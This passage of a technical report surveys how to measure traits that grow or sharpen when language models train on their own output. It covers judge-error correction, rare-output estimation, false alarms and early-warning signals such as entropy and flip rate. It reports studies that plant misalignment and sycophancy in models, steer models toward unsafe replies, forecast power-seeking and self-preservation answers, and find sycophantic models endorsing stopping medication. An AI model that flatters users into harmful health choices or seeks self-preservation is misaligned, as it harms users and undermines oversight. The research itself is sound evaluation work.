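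A valid interval has to include this uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides one, along with a method for dividing human labels between the two error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a simple resampling method that also handles grouped data. For a behavioural suite, you would resample the prompts, redraw s and c from binomial distributions based on the human labels, apply the correction, and repeat these steps 10,000 times.

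Judge errors distort comparisons between rounds less than estimates for a single round. If the judge's error rates stay constant, the measured change is the true change multiplied by s + c − 1, or 0.94 in this example. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using one calibration for several models assumes the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Self-training changes the responses, so the human-labelled set should include examples from both early and late rounds.

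When exceptions are very rare, it is often easier to read every response the judge flags, as with minority coverage, than to correct the rate. If 10,000 responses contain ten real exceptions, the same judge flags about 110 responses, of which about 100 are mistakes. Reading them removes the false exceptions but doesn't find the ones the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in transaction agents, argues that a judge's report of no failures can't bound the true rate without human labels. If a judge catches a fifth of exceptions, 3,000 responses with none flagged bound the rate at 0.5%, not 0.1%.

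### Reading probabilities from tokens

Forced-choice tests avoid sampling noise and judge error. The log-odds are the difference between the logits of the two answer tokens, and a difference of 6.9 corresponds to a probability of 0.999. The software should save these values in 32-bit precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so 0.999 rounds to 1.

Miller recommends next-token probabilities only for tests without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, you can average the answer's probability over several sampled reasoning chains. If you turn reasoning off, you may measure a different disposition. When Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on medical advice that was 75% harmful, the model's self-interest score changed by 1.2 points with reasoning on and by 30.4 points with reasoning off.

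Long answers pose a more basic problem because each exact text is so improbable. A 200-token response with an average of 0.3 bits of uncertainty per token typically has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, so a behaviour that appears 95% of the time is spread over too many texts to list. The probability of one fixed response can also rise because the model's wording has become less varied, even if the behaviour is no more common. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) mainly used fixed outputs because they take little compute to score, but sampled full answers in a smaller experiment because a fixed output misses other wordings.

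### Estimating rare outputs

If an exception has a probability of 0.1%, 500 samples have only a 39% chance of including one. Importance sampling instead draws responses from a second model, the proposal, that produces the exception more often. Each exceptional response gets a weight equal to its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of responses.

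Suppose the exception's true probability is 0.1%, the proposal produces it 20% of the time, and every exceptional response has the same weight. That weight is then 0.1% / 20% = 0.005. About 100 of 500 draws will be exceptions, which gives an estimate of 0.1% with a standard error of about 9% of that value. In practice the weights vary, which makes the estimate less precise.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made proposal distributions by adding to the model's internal activations a vector that pushed it towards unsafe responses. On 313 harmful requests to five open models, this method matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for sycophancy, tested with 20 prompts on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. But rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of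 a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%, so a near-zero rate on an anchor prompt may not hold for its paraphrases.

In a self-training loop, the round-0 model could also serve as the proposal distribution, since it still shows the minority behaviour often. You could reweight its saved responses using a later checkpoint's token probabilities. Angell and colleagues didn't test this. Over long responses, small differences in token probabilities can multiply until a few responses dominate the estimate.

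In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random prompt would make a model choose a particular next token. The models always chose the most likely token, so the only randomness was in the prompt. Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers, and target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They had first measured these probabilities with about four billion prompts, and they then gave each estimation method a budget of 65,536 model calls.

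Importance sampling searches for prompts that favour the target token. Activation extrapolation instead splits the model's final activations into two parts and treats them as independent. Recombining the parts turns n observations into n² artificial ones, without having to find a prompt that triggers the target. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat direct sampling. The tests covered only single output tokens and prompts made of independently drawn tokens, which is far from measuring a disposition in a long response.

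Using the same benchmark, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often estimated the rarest probabilities as exactly zero because it found no triggering prompt. Wu and Hilton had rescaled their estimates using the true probabilities, which would not be available in practice. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks the path to the rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities, so three steps with a probability of 0.1 each give 0.001. This method generally did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but activation extrapolation did better when underestimates were penalized more, because it tends to overestimate.

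*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses similar steps without access to the model's internals. It estimates the rates of overlong and repetitive responses with as few as 200 evaluations. The rates apply to an artificial distribution of prompts, and the method needs a graded score rather than a yes-or-no label.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They estimate the behaviour's probability p on each prompt, convert it to −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest values against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least that high. If one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%, the line predicts that one in 10,000 has a p of at least about 4.6% and one in 100,000 has a p of at least about 13%.

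For harmful chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and copying itself elsewhere, with varying system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 when no prompt in the small set had a probability above 0.5.

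This approach could suggest where exceptions survive in a sharpened model, but it extrapolates across prompts, not rounds. It also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the larger set, which isn't true of anchor prompts chosen for mixed behaviour.

### Trends and false alarms

Testing 20 traits in each of ten rounds means 200 comparisons with round 0. At the 5% level, about ten will look significant even if nothing has changed. Kaplan compared two samples from the same model and found this 5% error rate, with 2 of 40 self-interest comparisons wrongly indicating a difference.

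The simplest correction for multiple tests, Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 200 tests, the level falls from 0.05 to 0.00025, and the number of samples needed per round to distinguish 95% from 99% rises from about 280 to about 730.

Testing one trend per trait reduces the number of tests to 20. You can fit a line to the log-odds across rounds, or use a rank test, which checks whether later rounds tend to have higher values. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the traits reported as changed. You sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/20, and report the traits up to and including that one. If the five smallest are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05, you would report four traits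 with Benjamini–Hochberg and one with Bonferroni.

A significant trend doesn't show that training pushed the trait in a consistent direction, because random drift can also produce one. If six checkpoints differ only by sampling noise, the chance that their scores rise every time or fall every time is 2 in 720, or 0.3%. But if each round only copies the previous one, the trait drifts at random from where the last round left it, and the chance of five steps in the same direction is about 2 in 32, or 6%. Separating drift from a consistent push requires several independent training chains.

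Alarms also need checking with new samples from both round 0 and the later checkpoint. If sampling noise causes ten false alarms in 200 tests, a second test at the 5% level will confirm only 0.5 of them on average. Reusing the original round-0 responses would weaken this check, because an unusually low baseline could produce the same false alarm twice.

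## What repeated tests have found about traits across rounds

There are theoretical reasons to expect a model's biases to grow when it trains on its own output, but tests with planted traits have had mixed results. Traits rarely grew when models imitated their own responses, but often grew when each round trained the model to prefer its latest responses to its original ones. Most of these tests tracked the average strength of a trait, so they are better evidence about amplification than about sharpening.

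### The prediction that biases grow

Iterated learning is a theory from the study of cultural evolution, in which each learner learns from the output of the one before. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply a Bayesian version of it to language models. Every learner starts with the same prior P₀(h), which gives a probability to each hypothesis h about how to respond. After seeing its predecessor's data d, the learner updates by Bayes' rule:

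P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) · P₀(h).

Each learner picks the most probable hypothesis and uses it to generate data for the next learner. Ren and colleagues prove that after enough rounds the learners settle on a hypothesis at a peak of the prior. If a filter on the data rules out some hypotheses, the learners settle on a peak among the rest.

Much depends on whether the learner picks the most probable hypothesis. In an older proof that Guo and colleagues also build on, Griffiths and Kalish showed that a chain of Bayesian learners converges to the prior if each learner instead draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its posterior probability. The bias then stays the same size.

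Suppose one hypothesis makes 70% of responses cautious, the other makes 30% cautious, and the prior gives the first a probability of 0.6. Each learner sees two responses. If learners draw a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, they follow the cautious one in 60% of rounds over the long run. If they pick the most probable hypothesis, they follow the cautious one in 85% of rounds, because the prior decides whenever the two responses disagree. With only one response per learner, the prior never decides, and learners who pick the most probable hypothesis follow the cautious one in 50% of rounds. Picking the most probable hypothesis therefore doesn't guarantee that caution grows. Neither chain settles permanently on one hypothesis, since an unlikely pair of responses can always switch it to the other, so the proof describes an idealised limit.

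The theory also assumes that every learner starts from the same prior and that only data pass between rounds. A re-initialised loop fits these assumptions well. In a continual loop, each round starts from weights that the previous round changed, so the prior changes too.

### Tests with prompts and with fine-tuning

Ren and colleagues ran most of their tests by putting examples in the prompt, without changing weights. In one, the model had to work out which of five objects switched on a light. It wrote new examples from its rule, then inferred a rule from those examples in the next round. The entropy of the model's distribution over the 243 possible rules fell almost to zero. The researchers also planted a bias by naming one object "screen" and telling the model to turn off the screen after the experiment. When the model got no feedback on its rules, the final rule had the screen off in 70%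 to 90% of runs for two versions of GPT-3.5 and for Claude 3 Haiku, but in 20% for Mixtral-8x7B.

In a second test, a model wrote 20 new acronyms each round, based on those from the previous round. The model was biased toward acronyms that are common words. When common words made up 20% to 50% of the starting examples, they ended at 93% to 98%. When they made up 10%, they ended at 44%. When a filter passed only uncommon acronyms to the next round, the final share of common words was between 22% and 50%, so selection can limit a bias that would otherwise dominate.

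Only one of their experiments trained the weights, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) on Llama-2-7B. Another language model ranked the responses by helpfulness. Responses grew longer as training went on, but more slowly when the ranking model had instructions to prefer concise answers. The ranking model may itself have favoured long answers, so this result doesn't isolate the trained model's own bias.

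Guo and colleagues tested related predictions by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B in the re-initialised loops described earlier. Some of their results fit the idea that favoured forms displace the rest. After ten rounds with LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept 32% of its entropy, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. In a set of 200 English verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87%.

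Another measure didn't rise steadily. Guo and colleagues scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 in the starting text to 0.47 in round 3, then fell to 0.31 by round 10. It also rose before falling when the starting text was already highly regular, so the early rise wasn't just the removal of noise. Keeping the best 70% of passages, as judged on comprehension and summarisation tasks, held the score at 0.48, while keeping a random 70% did not help. Measuring only rounds 0 and 5 would have given 0.41 and 0.44, which looks like slow growth. The score measures a property of a body of text, not a disposition, and the training text was sampled at temperature 0.8, which by itself favours common forms.

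### Political slant in small models

The earlier evidence that a trait can grow comes from political bias. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own text and found that its continuations leaned further and further to the political right. Their simulations also showed that bias can grow without sampling error, so random drift isn't the only possible cause.

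*How GPT-2 Gets More Politically Biased Over Time*, a reprint of part of the study's first version, reports that before any fine-tuning, a classifier labelled 47.9% of GPT-2's articles as centrist and 46.8% as right-leaning. The right-leaning share rose after round 2. Right-leaning text was slightly less common than centrist text at the start, so its rise is amplification but not clearly sharpening. The shares are pooled over all the articles, so they don't show which slant the model favoured on each prompt.

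In a 2024 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues reported that two of their three strategies reduced both the bias and model collapse, the general degradation that comes from training on synthetic text. In the published version, they reported that the bias kept growing even when a strategy limited collapse. According to the later version, a model can pass every test of general text quality while its bias grows, so the bias needs to be measured separately.

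*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found instead that the share of politically neutral tweets rose over the rounds, although nearly all the tweets were still about politics. Its main experiments fine-tuned a fresh base model each round, chosen from four with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

Iterated learning can explain both results if GPT-2's prior leans right and the other models' priors favour neutrality. But because it could explain a shift in either direction, the prior needs to be measured independently. Researchers could test the explanation properly by sampling the untrained model on the anchor prompts and predicting the direction of the shift on each one before the loop starts.

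### Seven planted traits

The broadest test of dispositions is the study by Roe and colleagues, who evaluated more than 1,000 models. They studied seven traits:

- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- misalignment, which they planted with examples of risky financial advice
- hopelessness
- "lucky", a superstitious optimism
- sycophancy
- pessimism about NVIDIA's stock
- misanthropy.

To give the original model a trait, researchers trained it on a small set of examples that displayed the trait. The resulting starter model then generated data for the first round.

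| Training | Models | Each round starts from | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat responses | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Original model | Trait holds steady or fades |
| Imitating free-form documents | Qwen3-8B and 32B, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B | Original model | Trait holds steady or fades |
| Preference training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Latest model | Trait grows |
| Preference training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Original model | Little or no growth |

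GPT-4o-mini scored the responses to 12 questions per trait. Under the rule given earlier, a trait counts as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later is at least 15 points above the starter model's. If the starter model already scores above 85 out of 100, the trait can't qualify, however consistent the model becomes.

The NVIDIA label is also misleading. Roe and colleagues thought a view about one stock was too narrow to persist over many rounds, so they used questions and a judge that measured general caution. For example, one question asked whether to take on extra responsibilities at work.

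### Imitation usually preserved or lost the trait

Whether a trait grew under imitation depended on small changes in the amount of data. The lucky trait grew in Qwen3-4B when the starter model had learned from 24 examples and each round generated 30 or 40 responses. With 26 starter examples, it faded almost to zero by round 6. Hopelessness, which scored about 2 in the original Qwen model, reached 83 to more than 99 in a few runs but fell back to the baseline in runs with slightly different numbers of examples.

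More data made the results steadier. With 250 or 1,000 responses per round, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in one set of runs the trait lasted 20 rounds without growing. This resembles what pure copying would produce with large batches.

Of the 270 document trials, 12 met the definition of amplification: five for bliss, two for misalignment and five for the NVIDIA trait. In the main Qwen3-32B runs, amplification appeared with 30 documents a round but not with 50.

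It is hard to know how many of the 12 cases were real without knowing how noisy the scores were. With 12 questions, noise could give each average score a standard deviation of five points if individual scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. If three rounds were also eligible, an unchanged trait would meet the definition in about 4% of trials, which is close to the observed 12 out of 270. But some cases recurred when Roe and colleagues changed the batch size or learning rate, so chance probably doesn't explain all 12. The resampling control described earlier would give the false-alarm rate directly.

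### Repeating the runs that grew

Roe and colleagues reran several of the chat experiments in which a trait had grown. They first kept the same starter model and changed only the random seeds for later sampling and training. In the two cases they highlight, none of ten new runs reproduced the growth for lucky, and five of ten did for sycophancy. The totals over all the settings they repeated are less even:

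| Trait | Same starter model | Retrained starter model |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss, both learning-rate schedules | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continual loop | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Sycophancy grew again in five in ten runs in its most repeatable setting, but in one in eight across all four settings. Hopelessness grew again in more than half of the runs that kept the starter model. It is fair to call growth under imitation fragile for most of the traits, but less so for hopelessness.

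Much of the seemingly overwhelming evidence in the right-hand column that growth was a fluke may reflect how the researchers made the starter models. For each trait, they searched for the smallest number of examples that would push the score past a target. For hopelessness, 14 examples reached the 5% target, 16 reached the 40% target, and 18 pushed the score past 80%. Because such small changes had such large effects, a starter model retrained with a new random seed often never acquired the trait. Those runs show that planting the trait was unreliable, but they provide little evidence about whether an established trait would grow.

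The researchers chose to repeat settings in which a trait had already grown, so some of the original results were bound to be due to chance. A lower rate in new runs is therefore to be expected.

### Preference training made traits grow

The preference experiments used DPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In each round after the first, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. Training continued from the latest weights. The setup simulates users who consistently prefer a newer model's style, though no users took part.

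The lucky trait grew in every run that used 80, 120 or 160 response pairs per round. Bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. Traits also grew when the rejected responses came from the model two rounds back rather than the original model. The growth held across a range of batch sizes, although high learning rates made the responses much less coherent.

When every round started again from the original model, trait scores mostly stopped growing. The main text gives one exception, a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each round, but even then scores stopped rising after round 2. The appendix is more cautious about this exception, reporting that scores were slightly higher with the constant learning rate but generally persisted rather than grew, even with 600 pairs a round.

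A simplified calculation suggests why the starting weights matter. Suppose the original model shows a trait with probability 10% and the starter model shows it with probability 12%, a gap of 0.2 in log-odds. Suppose also that one round of preference training moves the model by half of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. If training continues from the latest weights, the gap grows by half each round, and the probability reaches 18% after three rounds, 34% after five and 95% after eight. If training restarts from the original weights each round, the gap halves each time and the trait fades back towards 10%.

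If a round moved the model by more than the whole gap, the trait would grow even with restarts. This may be why the exception involved more data and a learning rate that did not decay. A single pass from a fixed starting point can move the weights only a limited distance, which would explain the early plateau. The calculation also fits the continual runs, where Roe and colleagues noticed that scores stayed very close to the original model's in the early rounds and rose only later. The chosen and rejected responses could already differ in ways that the trait score did not pick up.

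In the setups Roe and colleagues tried, traits grew reliably only when the weights carried over between rounds and the training objective pushed the model away from earlier responses. Carrying the weights over wasn't enough on its own. When they ran the document experiment as a continual loop on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, they found no amplification. For hopelessness under imitation, continual and re-initialised loops behaved similarly.

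### Text became more varied as the trait grew

The study's most useful result for measuring sharpening concerns the branching factor, a measure of how many plausible next tokens a model has at each step. To estimate it, Roe and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and calculated the average negative log-probability per token of each response. They averaged the five results, exponentiated that average, and then averaged over prompts. The branching factor is therefore essentially token entropy on an exponential scale. A value of 1 means the model is certain of every token, while 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step.

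In the continual preference runs for the "lucky" trait, the branching factor rose in every run in which the trait grew, so the model became less predictable as it became more superstitious. In three runs, the branching factor then dropped sharply after round 2 or 3, and these were the runs in which coherence fell steeply. These three runs combined larger datasets with a weak penalty for moving away from the previous model: 120 pairs with β = 0.025, and 160 pairs with β = 0.025 or 0.05.

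Roe and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the trait's growth differs from mode collapse, in which a model falls back on a few stock outputs. That is reasonable as a claim about wording, but the rise doesn't show what happened to the disposition. Suppose plain responses average 0.3 nats of entropy per token and superstitious ones average 0.6, because there are many odd ways to talk about luck. If the superstitious share rises from 30% to 99%, the branching factor rises from about 1.48 to 1.82, while the entropy of the choice between the two behaviours falls from 0.61 to 0.06 nats. A team that measured only the branching factor would think the model had become more varied, even though it now responded superstitiously almost every time.

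The published result covers one trait in one 4-billion-parameter model, tested with 12 prompts and five responses to each. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that general diversity must fall when a trait strengthens. A later fall in the trait's measured level doesn't mean that the trait has weakened, because coherence also broke down in these runs.

### Coherence was an unreliable brake

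Roe and colleagues argue that trait growth is often self-defeating because the text degenerates. In one run with the "lucky" trait under imitation, the judge gave nearly the maximum trait score to responses that were mostly repeated emojis. Models with the "hopeless" trait repeated apologies or echoed the prompt. Such scores are weak evidence of a disposition, because a model that answers every question with four-leaf clovers isn't giving superstitious advice in any useful sense.

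Text that has lost coherence can still have low perplexity if it is repetitive, because a model can easily predict the next repeat from what came before. The researchers therefore also calculated perplexity on short blocks without the earlier context. They tracked sentence length and the share of emojis too.

Two sets of results weaken the argument that incoherence acts as a natural brake. In the preference runs, the judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high while the traits grew. Sentences became much shorter by round 4 in the example examined, but a developer who checked only the coherence score would probably have missed this. Some models that grew more sycophantic under imitation also stayed superficially fluent, even as they fell into formulaic praise and endorsed plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Such a model could reach users unnoticed, whereas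 one that writes only emoji probably would not.

### From average scores to behaviour probabilities

None of these trait scores directly shows whether a behaviour became near-deterministic, because they are all averages.

Averages very close to the limit are a little more informative. On a scale that ends at 100, at most 2% of responses can have scored 50 or lower if the average is 99, compared with 34% if the average is 83. Hopelessness reached scores in this range under imitation, but the high-scoring runs had collapsed into repetition. Some of the continual preference runs also levelled off at an extreme, and they are the most likely cases of a coherent model becoming near-deterministic. Confirming this would require separate results for each question, because the overall score would still be 95 if 11 of the 12 questions averaged 100 and the last averaged 40.

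The design of *Value Drifts* (2025) could answer the question more directly. It tracks the probabilities that a model's responses support, oppose or stay neutral on an issue, rather than scoring the strength of one trait. But its results are not evidence about self-training, because it follows a model through the stages of post-training. The data and training method can change between those stages, whereas a self-training loop repeats the same procedure.

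Measuring the probabilities of support, opposition and neutrality separately can reveal a change that an average hides. Suppose a model supports a proposal in 45% of responses, opposes it in 45% and stays neutral in 10%. Some rounds later, it supports the proposal in 2%, opposes it in 2% and stays neutral in 96%. An average that counts support as +1 and opposition as −1 is zero both times, although the model has become near-deterministic. The drift towards neutral tweets could likewise leave the average on a left–right scale unchanged. Applying the method to a self-training loop would mean recording the three probabilities for each anchor prompt in every round, which would also reveal polarisation between prompts.

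## Which measurements give early warning

A signal is useful as a warning if it changes before an ordinary benchmark does. Its lead time is the number of rounds or training steps between the signal crossing its alarm threshold and the benchmark crossing a threshold for visible change. Both thresholds are choices, and changing either can turn an early signal into a late one.

### Five measures of one sequence

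In the earlier example of repeated squaring, the probability of the favoured behaviour on one prompt rises from 0.60 to 0.998 in four rounds. The table shows five measures applied to that sequence.

| Round | Greedy choice | Majority probability | Log-odds | Entropy (bits) | Minority coverage at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Favoured | 0.600 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 100% |
| 1 | Favoured | 0.692 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 100% |
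| 2 | Favoured | 0.835 | 1.62 | 0.65 | 99.7% |
| 3 | Favoured | 0.962 | 3.24 | 0.23 | 71% |
| 4 | Favoured | 0.998 | 6.49 | 0.02 | 5% |

Log-odds give early warning because they double every round. Entropy falls by only 8% in the first round, and most of the loss comes in rounds 2 and 3. Minority coverage hardly changes until round 3 and then drops sharply. The greedy choice never changes, so it gives no warning.

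Coverage falls below 50% in round 4. If that is the visible change, an alarm for a doubling of log-odds gives three rounds of warning, since it goes off in round 1. An alarm for a 20% fall in entropy gives two rounds, and an alarm for a 50% fall gives one.

Lead time depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark scores greedy answers, the score never visibly changes, so there is no lead time to measure. If it scores sampled answers and the favoured answer is wrong, accuracy falls from 40% to 31% in the first round. With a threshold of five points for a visible drop, the change is visible in that round, two rounds before entropy has halved.

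With two behaviours on one prompt, log-odds and entropy are both functions of the same probability, so neither gives earlier warning than the other. An alarm set at half the starting entropy goes off at the same point as one set at a probability of 0.895 or log-odds of 2.14. Log-odds only make the early part of the change easier to see on a chart, and detecting it depends on the number of samples. With 32 responses to one prompt in each round, the rise of 0.41 in log-odds from round 0 to round 1 has a standard error of about 0.53, so noise would hide it. With 200 prompts that all behave this way, the standard error falls to about 0.04.

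When averaged over prompts, log-odds can miss a change that entropy detects. If caution becomes more likely on half of the prompts and less likely on the other half, its average log-odds can stay the same while average entropy falls. Entropy is therefore the safer early warning for a whole suite of prompts, while log-odds are more useful for following single prompts.

Real sequences can be less smooth. He et al. trained a model on a single math problem with a majority-vote reward, and drew 1,024 responses per step to measure the probability of the majority answer. It was 13% at step 1, 39% at step 10, 49% at step 15, 91% at step 20 and 99.8% at step 50. The answer's log-odds rose by about 0.14 per step between steps 5 and 15, by a total of 2.4 between steps 15 and 20, and by about 0.13 per step after that. They had risen by 1 by step 9, about 15 steps before the probability passed 95%. Measuring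 only every 15 steps would have given at most one warning.

Lead time also doesn't account for false alarms. A signal that triggers early in every run has a long lead time but can't distinguish runs that collapse from runs that stay healthy, so each signal needs to be tested on both.

### Entropy before perplexity

*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) makes the most direct case for entropy as an early warning. In the main experiment, Zhang repeatedly trained a small transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, in five runs with different seeds. Zhang measured next-token entropy on 2,000 fixed prompts. The planned share of generated text in the training data rose by 25 percentage points each generation, reaching 100% at generation 4. Zhang sampled this text at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, settings that favour likely words even without a filter.

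Zhang dated the alarm to the first generation in which entropy fell below half its starting value. In unclear cases, Zhang also accepted an alarm from representation drift, the distance the model's average internal activations had moved since the previous generation. Zhang dated visible collapse to the first generation in which validation perplexity rose above five times its lowest value so far and stayed there.

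The median alarm came at generation 4 and the median collapse at generation 6. Zhang reports a median lead time of two generations and says that the alarm came first in all five runs. The published quartiles contradict the claim about all five runs. The lower and upper quartiles are generations 4 and 6 for the alarms, and both are generation 6 for the collapses. With five runs, at least one alarm must have come at the same time as its collapse or later, under any of the usual definitions of a quartile. The planned schedule also removed the last real text at generation 4, so the schedule may partly explain when the alarms came.

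Zhang repeated the experiment with one GPT-2 run on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and published the values for every generation.

| Generation | Entropy | Share of starting entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 100% | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 88% | 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 76% | 23.0 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 61% | 25.2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 36% | 50.1 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 30% | 74.7 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 27% | 102.5 |
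| 7 | 0.87 | 25% | 130.0 |

Entropy first drops below half at generation 4. By then perplexity has risen from 30.9 to 50.1. The fivefold criterion requires a perplexity above 115, which the model doesn't reach until generation 7. The lead time is therefore three generations by Zhang's definitions, but zero if you count any perplexity above the starting value as visible change. The next table gives the lead time in generations for three alarms and three definitions of visible change.

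| Alarm | Perplexity starts to rise (generation 3) | Perplexity passes its starting value (generation 4) | Perplexity reaches five times its minimum (generation 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy down 10% (generation 1) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Entropy down 20% (generation 2) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Entropy down 50% (generation 4) | −1 | 0 | 3 |

The two more sensitive alarms go off before perplexity rises, under every definition of that rise. This supports Zhang's general point, as does a comparison of generations 1 and 3. Perplexity is almost the same in both, but entropy is 31% lower at generation 3, just before perplexity doubles.

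The difficulty is false alarms. In another GPT-2 run, Zhang kept 10% real text in the training data. Entropy fell to 49% of its starting value by generation 2, enough to set off even the least sensitive alarm. But perplexity never went above 34.0, and it finished at 29.7, slightly better than at the start. On this evidence, an entropy alarm can come early, but it doesn't distinguish a loop that will settle at a lower entropy from one that will collapse.

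An alarm should respond to large changes in entropy in either direction. One that responds only to falls would miss loops that flatten the distribution, as Srivastava's GPT-2 runs did at high training temperatures.

### Flip rate in majority-vote training

Majority-vote training provides a possible warning signal without extra measurements, because the software already records the winning answer to every problem at every step. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) track the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. For a single problem, the flip rate is the share of recent steps in which the majority answer changed. Neither version requires knowing the correct answer.

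Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B on four sets of mathematics problems, with 64 responses per problem in each vote. The flip rate typically peaked early and then fell as the votes settled, and pass@1 visibly dropped only after that. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama lost or never solved, the correct answer won the vote in about 58% of cases at the start and almost never in the last third of training. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the extinction window. It lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the harder AIME problems.

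The argument is based on the order of the curves, not on a lead time measured between two thresholds. In one case, there was no benchmark drop to predict. Majority-vote training raised Llama's average accuracy on MATH-500 from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though Lin and colleagues classify 53.8% of the problems as degraded and only 0.2% as newly learned. The gains came from the model more reliably solving problems it could already solve.

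The flip rate moves early because a modest lead for one answer is enough to make the majority stable. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model doesn't change between two votes of 64 responses. If the favoured answer has a probability of 0.50, the two votes have different majorities half of the time. At 0.60 this happens 10% of the time, and at 0.69 only about 0.1%. In the squaring example, the flip rate would therefore be close to zero after one round, when minority coverage is still almost 100%.

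After that, the flip rate gives almost no further information, because it is near zero at both 0.69 and 0.998. It is also near zero from the start for any problem where the model clearly favours one answer, right or wrong. Lin and colleagues therefore record whether each problem has ever had a high flip rate, which identifies the problems where the model used to switch between answers. A falling flip rate still doesn't show whether the model settled on the correct answer.

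The same count could work for behaviours, although Lin and colleagues didn't try it. You would count the anchor prompts whose most common label differs from the previous round. Suppose there are 200 prompts, 32 responses to each and two behaviours. If the more likely behaviour had a probability of 0.60 on every prompt, about 45 labels would change between two measurements without any training. At 0.69, about five would change. For a real suite, resampling an unchanged checkpoint shows how many labels change through sampling alone.

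### The lock-in law

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, try to predict which answer will win before majority-vote training begins. Their starting point is a question on which two answers are almost equally likely, so a few early votes can decide which one takes over. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the initial gap relative to the noise in the early votes:

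P(runner-up wins) = 1 − Φ((g + B) / (σ√η)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and g is the initial gap, the logarithm of the ratio between the two leading answers' probabilities. The effective step size η is the learning rate times a measure of how strongly training moves the gap. σ adds up the noise of all the votes, with later votes counting for less. B corrects for shared weights, because training that makes the trailing answers less likely also moves the two leaders, sometimes by different amounts. If every answer had its own parameter, B would be zero.

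Suppose B is zero and the gap equals σ√η. The runner-up before training then wins 16% of the time. At a quarter of the learning rate, the noise is half as large and the runner-up wins 2.3% of the time. But if B is −1.5 times σ√η at the original learning rate, the runner-up wins 69% of the time.

Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options. In the main experiments, each run trained a small set of added weights on one question and stopped when one answer letter reached a probability of 0.95. Before any training, they measured how an update to one letter's score would change the others, simulated each run 2,000 times, and fixed their predictions from the results.

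The simulations predicted outcomes better than a logistic regression that used the initial gap, the highest probability and the entropy, which are the measures a monitoring team would usually have. They did so even though the regression was fitted to the outcomes and the simulations used none. On the single-question runs with new settings or models, the simulations' Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast, was lower by 0.057 to 0.084. The formula nearly matched the simulations on questions where only two answers were in contention. Without B, the formula failed badly and needed a step size 12 to 40 times too large to fit the results.

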